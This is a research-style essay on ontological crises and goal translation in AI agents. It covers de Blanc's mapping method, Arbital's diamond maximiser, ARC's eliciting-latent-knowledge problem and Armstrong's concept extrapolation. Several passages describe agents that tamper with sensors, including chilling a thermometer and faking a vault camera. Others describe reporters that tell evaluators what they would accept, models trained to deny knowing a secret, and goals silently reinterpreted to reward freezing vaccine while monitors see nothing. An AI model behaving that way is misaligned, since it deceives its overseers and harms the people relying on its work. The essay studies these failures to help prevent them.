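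Tian and colleagues' remedy is a "round-trip check". A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and a penalty applies if the planned actions don't match that estimate. The table compares the success rates of the final plans under different remedies, without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% |
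| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% |
| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble | 61% | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% |
| Model retrained with corrected positions | 82% | not reported |

The check adds at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time, but in one task where the standard planner rarely lost a solution, it reduced success from 67 to 52 per cent. It also tests only for a mismatch between actions and predicted movement, so a plan can pass and still fail for another reason. Because the planner searches for plans that pass, a stronger planner might find more plans that pass but fail.

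Stopping the search early is one way to weaken optimisation. Another is to choose at random from the top tenth of plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. With 10,000 worthless plans, this reduces the average overestimate from 3.9 to about 1.75. If ten of the 10,000 are disasters that the model rates very highly, the chance of choosing one falls from near certainty to 1 per cent. However, the agent gives up some value whenever the highest-scoring plan really is good. Repeated choices also add to the risk, and after 100 of them there is a 63 per cent chance that the agent has chosen at least one disaster.

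On the wall task, correcting the training data worked better than any change to the planner. A frozen agent can't retrain its own model, but its developers can do so between versions if they know what is wrong. Tian and colleagues could look for the cause because they had a simulator, where hundreds of plans could fail without doing harm.

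## Ontological crises: when the world no longer fits the model's terms

On the wall task, the model was wrong about a quantity, the distance each action would move the agent, and better data corrected it. A model's terms can also be the problem. If light can ruin a vaccine and the model represents only temperature, no change to its probabilities will help. Somebody has to replace the ontology, and a goal written in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones. In his 2011 paper, de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that an agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goal again.

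### A goal that loses its atoms

De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its ontology, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined and may not appear at all. Its utility function still takes a description of moving atoms as input, but the new model doesn't provide one.

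People can go through something similar. LessWrong's entry on the term gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that depended on the old picture of the world stop making sense, and the person has to work out new ones.

Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they adopted quantum mechanics, using a definition that works for quantum systems and agrees with the classical one in ordinary conditions. A good translation therefore exists in this case, but the agent needs a way to find it.

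De Blanc wanted a systematic procedure for this. In practice, he expected an agent to consider many possible ontologies at once. The programmer would write a utility function for an ontology that people understand, and a program would translate that function into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. His paper deals with a simpler case, in which an agent has a goal defined over an old ontology, $O_0$, and considers a new, more accurate one, $O_1$.

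### Choosing a translation map

The method applies to finite state models, which have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. It then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Each action has its own matrix $T^x$ of transition probabilities, and a single matrix $A$ contains the observation probabilities. Each column gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes from one state. The two models must have the same possible actions and observations.

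The translation map $\phi$ gives, for every state of the new model, a probability distribution over states of the old one. The translated goal is therefore an average of old scores:

$$U'(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r)$$

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. The map should match the models exactly when their structures are identical and come close when they are nearly identical. He expects the two models to resemble each other somewhat because both describe the same reality.

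He measures the resemblance by how well each model can simulate the other, an idea that computer scientists call bisimulation. This requires a second map, $\psi$, from the old states to the new ones. (De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it may not be a true inverse.) To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old model's transition, and translate the result back. In matrix form this is $\psi T_0^x \phi$, and it should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated states should lead to the same observations. De Blanc therefore looks for the pair of maps that minimises

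$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi\big)$$

The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in both observation terms, which would make the matrix sizes incompatible, but the terms above follow from his explanation in words.

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For a column with true probabilities $p_i$ and approximate probabilities $q_i$, it equals $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, and de Blanc sums this over all columns. The total is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation assigns zero probability to something that can happen in the model it approximates.

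### From four locations to five

De Blanc tests the criterion on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four locations score 0, 0, 0 and 1. In the matrix for moving right, each of the first three columns contains a single 1, in the row for the next location to the right. The fourth column has its 1 in the fourth row, because the agent can go no further. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks it should obviously still stand at the right end. Standing one step short of the end is just about arguable, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be strange.

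His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. This kind of search can get stuck, and his runs settled on several different answers. The table shows the best result from 10 runs, with locations numbered from the left. Where a map sends one location to several, the probabilities are in brackets.

| Starting location | Where $\phi$ sends it (new corridor to old) | Where $\psi$ sends it (old corridor to new) |
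|---|---|---|
| First | first | first |
| Second | second | second (0.715), third (0.270) or first (0.014) |
| Third | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | fourth (0.715), third (0.283) or first (0.001) |
| Fourth | third | fifth |
| Fifth | fourth | no such location |

The map $\phi$ sends the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The locations next to the ends also keep their places, and the middle location becomes an even mixture of the two old interior locations. The translated goal is

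$$(0,\,0,\,0,\,1)\,\phi = (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1)$$

so the agent goes to the right end, as it should.

The two corridors can simulate each other only roughly. Suppose the agent is in the new middle location and moves right, which takes it to the fourth location with certainty. Translated into the old model, the agent starts in the second or third location with about equal probability. The move changes these to the third and fourth, and translating back gives a probability of $0.503 \times 0.715 \approx 0.36$ for the correct answer, about 0.50 for the right end and 0.14 for not having moved. When translated to the other model and back, the old locations return to themselves at least 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle location does so only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers a state therefore holds for the old locations but not for the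 new middle one.

The example is also easy because the agent can see the ends, and its goal happens to be about the right end. If a map sent the new right end to an interior location, the old model would rule out what the agent sees at that end, and the total would be infinite. The observations therefore almost determine where the right end goes.

Suppose the designers wanted the agent to stand in the third of the old corridor's four locations, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. In the new corridor these are different places, and the original goal doesn't specify which one mattered. De Blanc's map gives a score of 1 to the place next to the right end and 0.496 to the third from the left. That may be sensible, but the criterion behind it uses no information about what the designers wanted.

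### Limits of the method

De Blanc presents the work as a starting point. He calls his method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the models use time steps of different lengths, and when their states are continuous. He also questions his own distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. One could instead write a single model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have the agent extend them to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values, since this might help us build agents that pursue those values.

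In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter thought the choice of an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that it was far too early to look for an algorithm. Another questioned de Blanc's use of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. The complete criterion partly avoids this problem because it compares the models in both directions, so swapping them doesn't change the total. The paper still doesn't explain why this measure would preserve what people value.

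Colthurst (2013) argues that an agent seldom has to build the map from nothing, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests one. Special relativity, for example, came with new rules for combining velocities. His larger objection is that the translated goal may be wrong even if the map is right. Suppose an agent scores its position on a line from 0 to 9, then learns that the line really has 100 positions. If each old position becomes ten new ones, positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so an agent that wanted to reach the end of the line has no reason to go past position 90.

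A commenter replied that de Blanc's map gives probabilities, so the translated score can rise gradually. De Blanc's corridor example supports this, because if the four old locations had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would score 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

In a harder example from Colthurst, a robot prefers a guaranteed amount of some resource to an even chance of twice as much. If it then discovers a second resource that its old ontology didn't include, its attitude to risk with the first doesn't determine how much risk to take with the second. Colthurst says there is no predetermined right answer, and that designers must supply preferences about how to extend the robot's existing preferences.

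The corridor may also give too favourable an impression because everyone agrees on the answer. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that discussions of AI and ontological crises tend to use crises where people can easily see how they would want to resolve them.

### A program that makes diamonds

De Blanc's agent knows how both of its models represent the corridor, but Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers agents that may lack this knowledge. It asks how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. The goal looks easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example uses diamond to avoid the complications of human values.

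Two things can still go wrong. The first is an unknown substrate: the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since carbon atoms contain protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks may be made of something smaller. The second is an unknown representation: the programmers may know exactly what diamonds are but not how the agent's model represents them.

AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, has the second problem in an extreme form. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory input, and only the predictions have a known format. A program might contain a detailed simulation of the room, but no general rule exists for finding the diamonds in it. In one example from Arbital, a program makes good predictions by simulating an entire universe in which a superintelligent civilisation tries to guess AIXI's next input. A utility function would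 have to decode the civilisation's thoughts to count the diamonds in the real world.

A readable model with a fixed ontology solves this problem. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a design whose programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. All its hypotheses are simulated universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. A fixed rule converts the light reaching a simulated webcam into predictions of what the real webcam will record. The agent can revise its beliefs about where the atoms are and what they will do, but not about whether the world is made of them.

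Arbital then places this agent in the real universe. It sees the results of quantum experiments, which no ordinary arrangement of classical atoms would produce. The simplest explanation it can express is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent would therefore try to maximise diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

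Forbidding a hypothesis has the same effect as not caring about it. Suppose an agent does allow for a universe made of quarks, with probability $p$, but gives every outcome there the same score $c$. If its actions don't affect $p$, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$p\,c + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, \text{classical atoms}]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice. AIXI-atomic likewise chooses its actions based only on their results in worlds where carbon atoms are fundamental. When the designers chose a convenient notation for diamonds, they also unintentionally determined which possible worlds would affect the agent's choices.

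A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, but gives no formula for it. The step also involves value judgements, because once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in persons. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities implicitly answers that question.

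An agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but Arbital notes that its goal must then include a definition of "programmer", which might fail in the same way. An agent looking for programmers made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields. A commenter thinks this problem arises only from writing goals directly in a hand-built ontology. If an agent learned what a programmer is from experience, the same learning could adjust the concept to a new physical theory. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently came up with a similar response, and that everyone seems to agree that writing goals directly in this way won't work for real AI systems.

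That objection makes Arbital's problem look less urgent for agents that learn their concepts and keep learning. But it doesn't help designers who freeze a readable ontology and write the goal in its terms, because the commenter regards that approach as a dead end.

### When the agent may not change its ontology

De Blanc's definition covers only agents that may upgrade or replace their ontology. In an online discussion of such crises, a commenter argued that an AI whose prior beliefs and goal share one ontology can never abandon it. If new evidence doesn't fit, the AI will become increasingly confused or, if its model is flexible enough, explain the evidence in the old terms. The utility function still applies in both cases, but it may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended.

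This is correct about the definition, since a frozen agent always has some state to score and so its goal never becomes undefined. AIXI-atomic is an example of the second outcome, because it never stops counting type-6 objects. The likely outcome depends on what the designers have fixed.

An agent whose encoder and transition model are both fixed can't construct anything new. Its model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the true state. Suppose the cold-store model assumes that the stock is either all warm or all cold, and stays that way all night. In the model, a thermometer reading is low with probability 0.9 if the stock is cold and 0.1 if it is warm. In fact, the boxes near the door are warm and the rest are cold, and shifting air makes low and high readings equally likely.

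Each low reading multiplies the odds that the stock is cold by 9, and each high reading divides them by 9. After 100 readings, it would be quite normal to have ten more of one kind than the other, and the odds would then be

$$9^{10} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion to one}$$

The agent may be almost certain that all the stock is cold, and later almost certain that all of it is warm, even though half the boxes are warm the whole time. Chance determines which conclusion it favours, and later readings can reverse it, so the agent is confused but not hesitant. This controller still runs the cooling although it comprehends very little, whereas the LessWrong entry suggests that an AI that lost all ability to comprehend the world would pose no threat.

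The confusion can at least be detected. The model predicts about 90 low readings in 100 if the stock is cold and about 10 if it is warm, so a monitor that counted 50 would show that something was wrong.

The more flexible case can be worse. Suppose the designers fix only the vocabulary, in which the world consists of boxes that are each either warm or cold. The agent may learn how many boxes there are and what rules connect them to its readings. The goal gives one point for every cold box. The store really contains one box of vaccine, which can be warm, slightly too warm, properly cold, or frozen. The sensors respond differently to each condition, and freezing ruins the vaccine.

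One box with two states can't account for four patterns of readings, so the agent adopts a model with two boxes, A and B, and uses them like the digits of a binary number.

| Actual condition | Box A | Box B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | warm | warm | 0 |
| Slightly too warm | warm | cold | 1 |
| Properly cold | cold | warm | 1 |
| Frozen | cold | cold | 2 |

This model can predict every reading as well as a model with the right four conditions. But "Box A is cold" no longer means that any particular box is cold, because the agent uses it as one digit of a code. The goal still returns a score, but frozen vaccine now scores highest. A strong planner would therefore freeze the stock, even though an inspector who looked up the goal would correctly read that it rewards cold boxes.

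There are 24 ways to assign the four combinations to the four conditions, and all of them allow the same predictions. Properly cold stock gets the highest score in only 6 of them. A preference for simple models might favour one assignment over another, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the one the designers would want.

A monitor that compares predictions with observations would not detect the problem, because the predictions are accurate. Someone who read the model might notice that it contains two boxes where the store contains one, but this would be much harder to spot in a model with millions of hidden objects. The LessWrong entry says the worst case for a very capable AI is that its old goals remain in use after the crisis, which a design like this one guarantees.

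Also fixing the number of boxes and the rules would prevent the reinterpretation, but it would return the agent to one box with two states and leave it confused instead. A richer vocabulary would make both failures less likely. Arbital suggests a language of causes and categories in which the best explanation of the world would already contain a category for diamond. It warns that this could still fail if the language's only natural way to describe the environment were to simulate some other program, as AIXI-atomic does.

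Developers who want to repair a frozen agent must eventually replace its ontology themselves, and then they face de Blanc's problem of translating the goal. They can take their time and ask people what the old goal was for. The next section discusses other designs, which try to translate the goal while the agent keeps learning.

### How often the terms will fail

Goals about ordinary things may lose their meaning less often than the standard examples from physics suggest. The concepts of apples and tables barely changed when physicists discovered atoms and then quantum mechanics. Wentworth's gas example suggests a reason. Anyone who wants to predict how the gas will behave should track its temperature, whatever its particles turn out to be. Colthurst's point about relativity also supports this view. A new theory has to explain the old one's successes, which usually shows how the old terms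 relate to the new ones.

On this view, designers can avoid most crises by writing goals about boxes and temperatures instead of particles. The history of science gives this some support, mostly for concepts that people use to predict and handle physical objects, and less for concepts such as "person", where people already disagree about unusual cases.

Arbital argues that this problem is likely to arise well before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds through calculation alone. A utility function that relied on finding the old representation would then fail, even though the agent had learned nothing unexpected about the physical world. Arbital adds that people have known about quantum fields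 for less than a century, so even the current account of what everything is made of has not been tested for long.

The argument about efficient representations applies to agents that reorganise their own models. A completely frozen agent can't do this, so freezing prevents what Arbital considers the most likely early cause of a crisis. Freezing does not address variables that were missing from the start, which are a more ordinary danger than new physics. For example, the cold-store model could fail because the supplier changes the formula and the new vaccine is sensitive to light.

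Nobody seems to have measured how often ontological crises happen, and both sides argue mainly from examples. The examples suggest that a discovery in fundamental physics would rarely disturb a goal about vaccine in a cold store, but an everyday fact missing from the model could easily do so within a few years. The risk is greater for an agent that works in a hospital or an economy, because its model could be missing far more of the facts that matter there.

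## Letting the agent learn while its goal stays in the old terms

A controller with a completely fixed model can't learn that light ruins the new vaccine. If it can restructure its model, its goal can come to reward frozen stock. A commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises suggested a compromise in which designers permanently anchor the agent to its first ontology for judging outcomes, but let it build whatever other models it needs to predict them.

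### Two models and a map between them

The designers wrote the goal $U$ in the fixed ontology, and a second model makes the predictions. At time $t$ this learning model has the transition probabilities $T_t$, and a translation map like de Blanc's, $\phi_t$, gives the probability that a new state $s'$ counts as an old state $r$. The planner chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} T_t(s' \mid s, a) \sum_r \phi_t(r \mid s')\, U(r)$$

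$U$ never changes, so it has no time index, but the map needs one because it has to change whenever the learning model reorganises its states.

In the cold store, the learning model could discover that ice on the coils makes strong cooling unreliable. It would then predict the result of each setting more accurately and convert each prediction into "warm" or "cold" for scoring, so the controller would stop repeating the frozen model's mistake.

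However, the fixed goal constrains the agent much less than it seems to. Let $V$ be any function that gives the new states scores between 0 and 1, including one that rewards freezing the vaccine. Now choose the map so that $\phi(\text{cold} \mid s) = V(s)$. Since cold scores 1 and warm scores 0, the translated goal is

$$V(s) \times 1 + [1 - V(s)] \times 0 = V(s)$$

For any goal in this range, there is therefore a map that makes the agent pursue it while $U$ stays exactly as the designers wrote it. A reviewer who confirms that $U$ is unchanged still has to check the map to know what the agent will do. The planner will also find states that the map wrongly translates as "cold", just as it finds errors in a transition model.

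The same commenter proposed a variant in which the agent may redefine its goal in a new ontology, but only after finding a mapping under which the old and new ontologies give the same answers to questions of value. If it never finds one, it keeps the old terms. The difficulty is deciding which questions to test. Suppose the new model represents light as well as temperature. If the test covers every possible situation, cold vaccine that light has ruined must get the same score as usable cold vaccine, so the goal can never account for light. If the test covers only boxes that people have already judged, all of which were kept in the dark, then a goal that counts light damage and a goal that ignores it will both pass.

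Another participant thought an agent could get through an ontological crisis if it kept a set of labelled examples to define its terms. Developers could then train the map on cases where people know the right answer.

### Why correct answers don't determine the map

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this training might produce the wrong map. The title is their name for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about things people can't observe.

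In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices. A predictor uses the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video that would follow. Many plans are too complicated for people to understand, so the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos people would approve. One plan might stop a thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. In either case, the predicted video ends with what appears to be the diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

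Developers therefore add a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on scenes that people fully understand, for example with a weak AI operating the vault. Two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- The **direct translator** finds the variables that represent the diamond and converts them into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those positions.
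- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Let $z$ be the predictor's state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts, $f$ the direct translation and $h$ a person's judgement of the video. In every training scene,

$$f(z) = h(v(z))$$

so training has no reason to prefer one reporter to the other. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 scenes, the simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,900, so training would favour the simulator. The difference appears when a stronger AI finds a way of tampering that people can't detect. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

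The two-model design makes the wrong map especially easy to find. The frozen model comes with its own encoder, $E_0$, which infers "warm" or "cold" from the thermometer. If $o(s)$ is the reading that the learning model predicts in state $s$, the agent can translate with

$$\phi_{\text{sim}}(s) = E_0(o(s))$$

This map requires no understanding of the new model's variables, and it is right whenever the thermometer shows the vaccine's actual temperature. But the agent scores as well by chilling the thermometer as by cooling the vaccine, so its goal is again about its inputs. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns of the same outcome for human concepts, because a search for just any mapping between the two models may find the simulator.

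Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and looked for a way each could fail. The table gives some of them.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and supplies the labels | Simulating an observer would miss the operator's tricks | It reasons as well as it can in human terms, and misses only attacks based on physics that people don't know |
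| AI assistants first teach people more about the world | People could label harder scenes | Training may find knowledge more cheaply than any process people can follow |
| Prefer simpler reporters | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The translator grows with the predictor's model, but the simulator doesn't |
| Penalise reliance on results computed late, such as the final video | The translator can answer before the video is complete | The predictor may know that people will be fooled before it knows whether the theft will happen |
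| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | The translator fits only one, but the simulator needs only a video | The simulator can recognise its own predictor and give nonsense for others |

These are worst-case arguments. A remedy fails if it would choose the wrong reporter for any plausible predictor, so the table doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues left some options open, including limiting the reporter's computation. That might work because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, but they hadn't found training data that would guarantee the translator an advantage.

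Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical videos. In one world the diamond is safe, while in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A simulator must give the same answers for both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. The reward would still need to ensure that the answers differ because of the diamond rather than some other hidden fact.

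### The problem in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand far better why it is difficult. The main theoretical result of 2026 helps explain the difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

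Friedl and colleagues' main example is an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about sunshine, and the training reward can't depend directly on sunshine. An agent that reports its own beliefs may therefore earn the same reward as one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept. Friedl and colleagues say the result also applies to systems that only make predictions, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

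The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely, and it doesn't exclude methods that examine the agent's internal workings. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 test of such a method, in which Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. Probes attached to the middle layers could often recover the right answer regardless of what the model wrote. In 2025, other researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying they knew it, and compared ways of extracting it.

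In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could tell when a probe had found them. Developers of the vault couldn't check this in the cases that matter most. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies a situation closer to theirs. There, a network trained on trusted examples can learn to predict either what the sensors collectively indicate or what is really true, and only the second is useful once someone tampers with the sensors.

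Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, instead tried changing the training data so that each example includes a description of how reliable its evaluator is. When the model is in use, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope the model will answer accordingly.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model judged a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for disagreeing and $s$ points for agreeing. The experimenters varied $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5 in training and described its level in the prompt. They then tested the model with a description corresponding to $s = 0$. It agreed with 21.6 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent after the same training without descriptions.

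The runs behind this average varied widely, and three of the nine failed to produce the effect. The task was also much easier than the vault, because the experimenters knew every sum and honesty already earned more than flattery whenever $s$ was below 1. The experiment therefore shows that a model can extrapolate from descriptions of its evaluators, but not that it would report facts no evaluator could check. In a second experiment, on politically biased writing, the method raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before the biased training, so the method recovered only part of the loss.

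### Noticing when a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, starts from the moment when the old terms stop giving a clear answer. He calls this "model splintering". Suppose a new model represents everything the old one did and adds some features. Let $q$ be the function that turns a new state into an old one by ignoring the additions. A reward $R^*$ in the new model preserves the old reward $R$ if

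$$R^*(s) = R(q(s))$$

in the situations that the old model covered. Many different rewards may satisfy this. In one of Armstrong's examples, a machine sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs, and the original reward counts red objects. Once the model also represents texture, a reward for smooth objects fits the old data just as well. The two come apart when a furry red cube arrives.

Adding features doesn't always cause splintering. If the new model distinguishes several shades of red, but every shade occurs only on smooth cubes, the possible rewards still agree. Armstrong excludes artificial alternatives, such as counting all the red objects except one, by requiring the new reward to be "natural", which roughly means simple. He has no exact standard for naturalness, so he treats splintering as a matter of degree.

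One reader distinguished between a system that changes its own features and one that meets unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may misjudge a white cat even though its model hasn't changed. Freezing an agent's model stops it from changing its features, but it can still meet unfamiliar inputs. Armstrong replied that remedies for one problem may also work for the other.

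Armstrong's remedy is concept extrapolation. The agent detects that its reward has several natural extensions, works out what they are, and either asks people which one they meant or acts cautiously. Asking helps when people have a preference that the training data didn't express. If they have never considered the question, their first answer may not settle it. Armstrong wants the agent to distinguish these two cases.

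In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simple video game. The player moves through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. The experimenters then put the coin in random places. Their agent, ACE, explored 50 of the new levels without rewards and produced both candidate goals. A person chose between them by looking at two images, and the agent then trained further on the chosen goal. The table gives the results on 50,000 levels.

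| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The person's single choice helped considerably, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well an agent trained on the real reward in these levels would have done, so the remaining failures could come from a poorly learned goal or from poor play. Outsiders also can't check the method because the algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI.

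A simpler remedy for this game is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread across only the last 20 per cent of each level. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary, whereas concept extrapolation is meant for features that nobody thought to vary in training.

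Aligned AI also released a set of images for testing such methods. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every other face has "SAD". Some unlabelled images pair a face with the wrong word, and the system must produce one classifier for faces and another for words. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had introduced a method that trains several classifiers to fit the same labels while making different predictions on unlabelled images. According to the company, that method works best when about half the unlabelled images are mismatched, while its own needs fewer mismatched images. Mostly random answers can score 0.75 on the test, and a reader of the announcement reported the company's score as 0.92.

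Both tests have only two candidate goals. If 20 features of usable vaccine had always occurred together, there would be 20 candidate goals based on one feature each and many more based on combinations. An agent could ask about a few of them, but it might leave out the one people cared about.

How cautiously the agent acts also depends on the rule it uses to choose between plans. Suppose it doesn't know whether people care about the vaccine's present temperature or its total exposure to heat. Plan A scores 1.0 on the first goal and 0.3 on the second, while plan B scores 0.6 on both. The cautious version of ACE maximises the average score, which favours plan A by 0.65 to 0.60, whereas maximising the lower score favours plan B. The second rule gives better protection if people care about total exposure, but it can make the agent give up a lot to satisfy an implausible candidate goal.

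A commenter argued that a highly capable agent wouldn't have this problem, because anything that can do science must notice competing hypotheses and test them. Such an agent probably would notice that its goal was ambiguous, but if the designers have fixed its current estimate as the goal, it has no reason to ask them which interpretation they meant.

### Changing the model only between versions

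Designers can avoid continuous translation by keeping everything fixed between reviewed versions. Reviewers either approve each new model and its goal together or keep the old ones. Slow learning, which a commenter suggested for LeCun's architecture, has a similar purpose, but with reviewed versions, nothing changes until people approve it.

The reviewers could begin by looking for every kind of state where the new goal $U_{n+1}$ gives a different score from the translated old goal, $U_n(\phi(s))$. Some differences will be errors in the map, and others will be improvements. For example, in a revised cold-store model that includes light, the score for cold but light-damaged vaccine should fall. Reviewers can approve this change because they know what the vaccine is for, whereas an automatic test for agreement would reject it.

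*What's a good ontology?* (2015) offers a rough test based on de Blanc's work: small changes to an ontology should leave the utility function nearly the same. A large change in scores after a minor revision is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of an error, since adding one variable for light might correctly change the scores of half the boxes.

Reviewers would also have to check the map in cases where the sensors are misleading. They could chill a thermometer while leaving the stock warm, then open the boxes and test the vaccine. The correct map would give "warm", while a map that only simulates the old encoder would give "cold". This check works only for deceptions that the reviewers can stage and detect, so it doesn't solve ARC's problem for more capable systems. If developers keep retraining the map until the reviewers approve, it can also learn to simulate the reviewers'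 judgement.

Developers who compare each version of the model only with the previous one can miss an ambiguity in the goal. In an example based on Armstrong's, a model represents only colour, and in training every red object is a cube. Developers first extend the model to a wider world in which red objects come in many shapes. Counting red objects is still the only natural goal, since the model still represents only colour. They then add shape to the model, and the goal of counting red objects carries over again. Neither step looks ambiguous, but comparing the final model directly with the training data would show that "count cubes" fits just as well. Armstrong therefore recommends going back to the original training situation each time.

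Small errors can build up too. If each revision preserves the correct score in 99 per cent of cases, and the errors fall independently, then after 20 revisions the share that has survived every step is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A permanent set of cases with known answers would help reviewers to notice this, although they would need new cases for each new feature.

The hardest part may be understanding the new model. Christiano and colleagues worry that the best model might have no variable for a familiar thing such as a diamond. They suggest that people might still work out how the model relates to their own concepts by studying it directly. They compare this to receiving the code that simulates our universe and a program that displays the results. Matching the code to everyday objects might take only a few years, even if discovering it would take tens of thousands. The right correspondence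 might also be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with this hope because they couldn't say how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive.

If the reviewers can't understand a new version, they can reject it and keep the old one. They don't have that chance when an agent updates its own map, because the agent may act on a bad translation before anyone has looked at it.

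### A goal that doesn't point inside a model

Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, rejects defining an AI's goal by pointing to something inside the AI's model. It argues that such goals will fail when the AI's ontology changes and won't carry over as the AI improves itself. It would instead write the goal entirely in mathematics, with no human concepts for the AI to interpret, and design a new kind of AI that takes such a goal as input.

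Orthogonal considers a goal good if an imaginary reasoner with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions when pursuing it. A real AI would have to approximate those actions. Orthogonal wants a goal that becomes reliable above a certain level of ability and stays reliable however capable the AI becomes. It expects goals inside a model to work only up to some level of ability.

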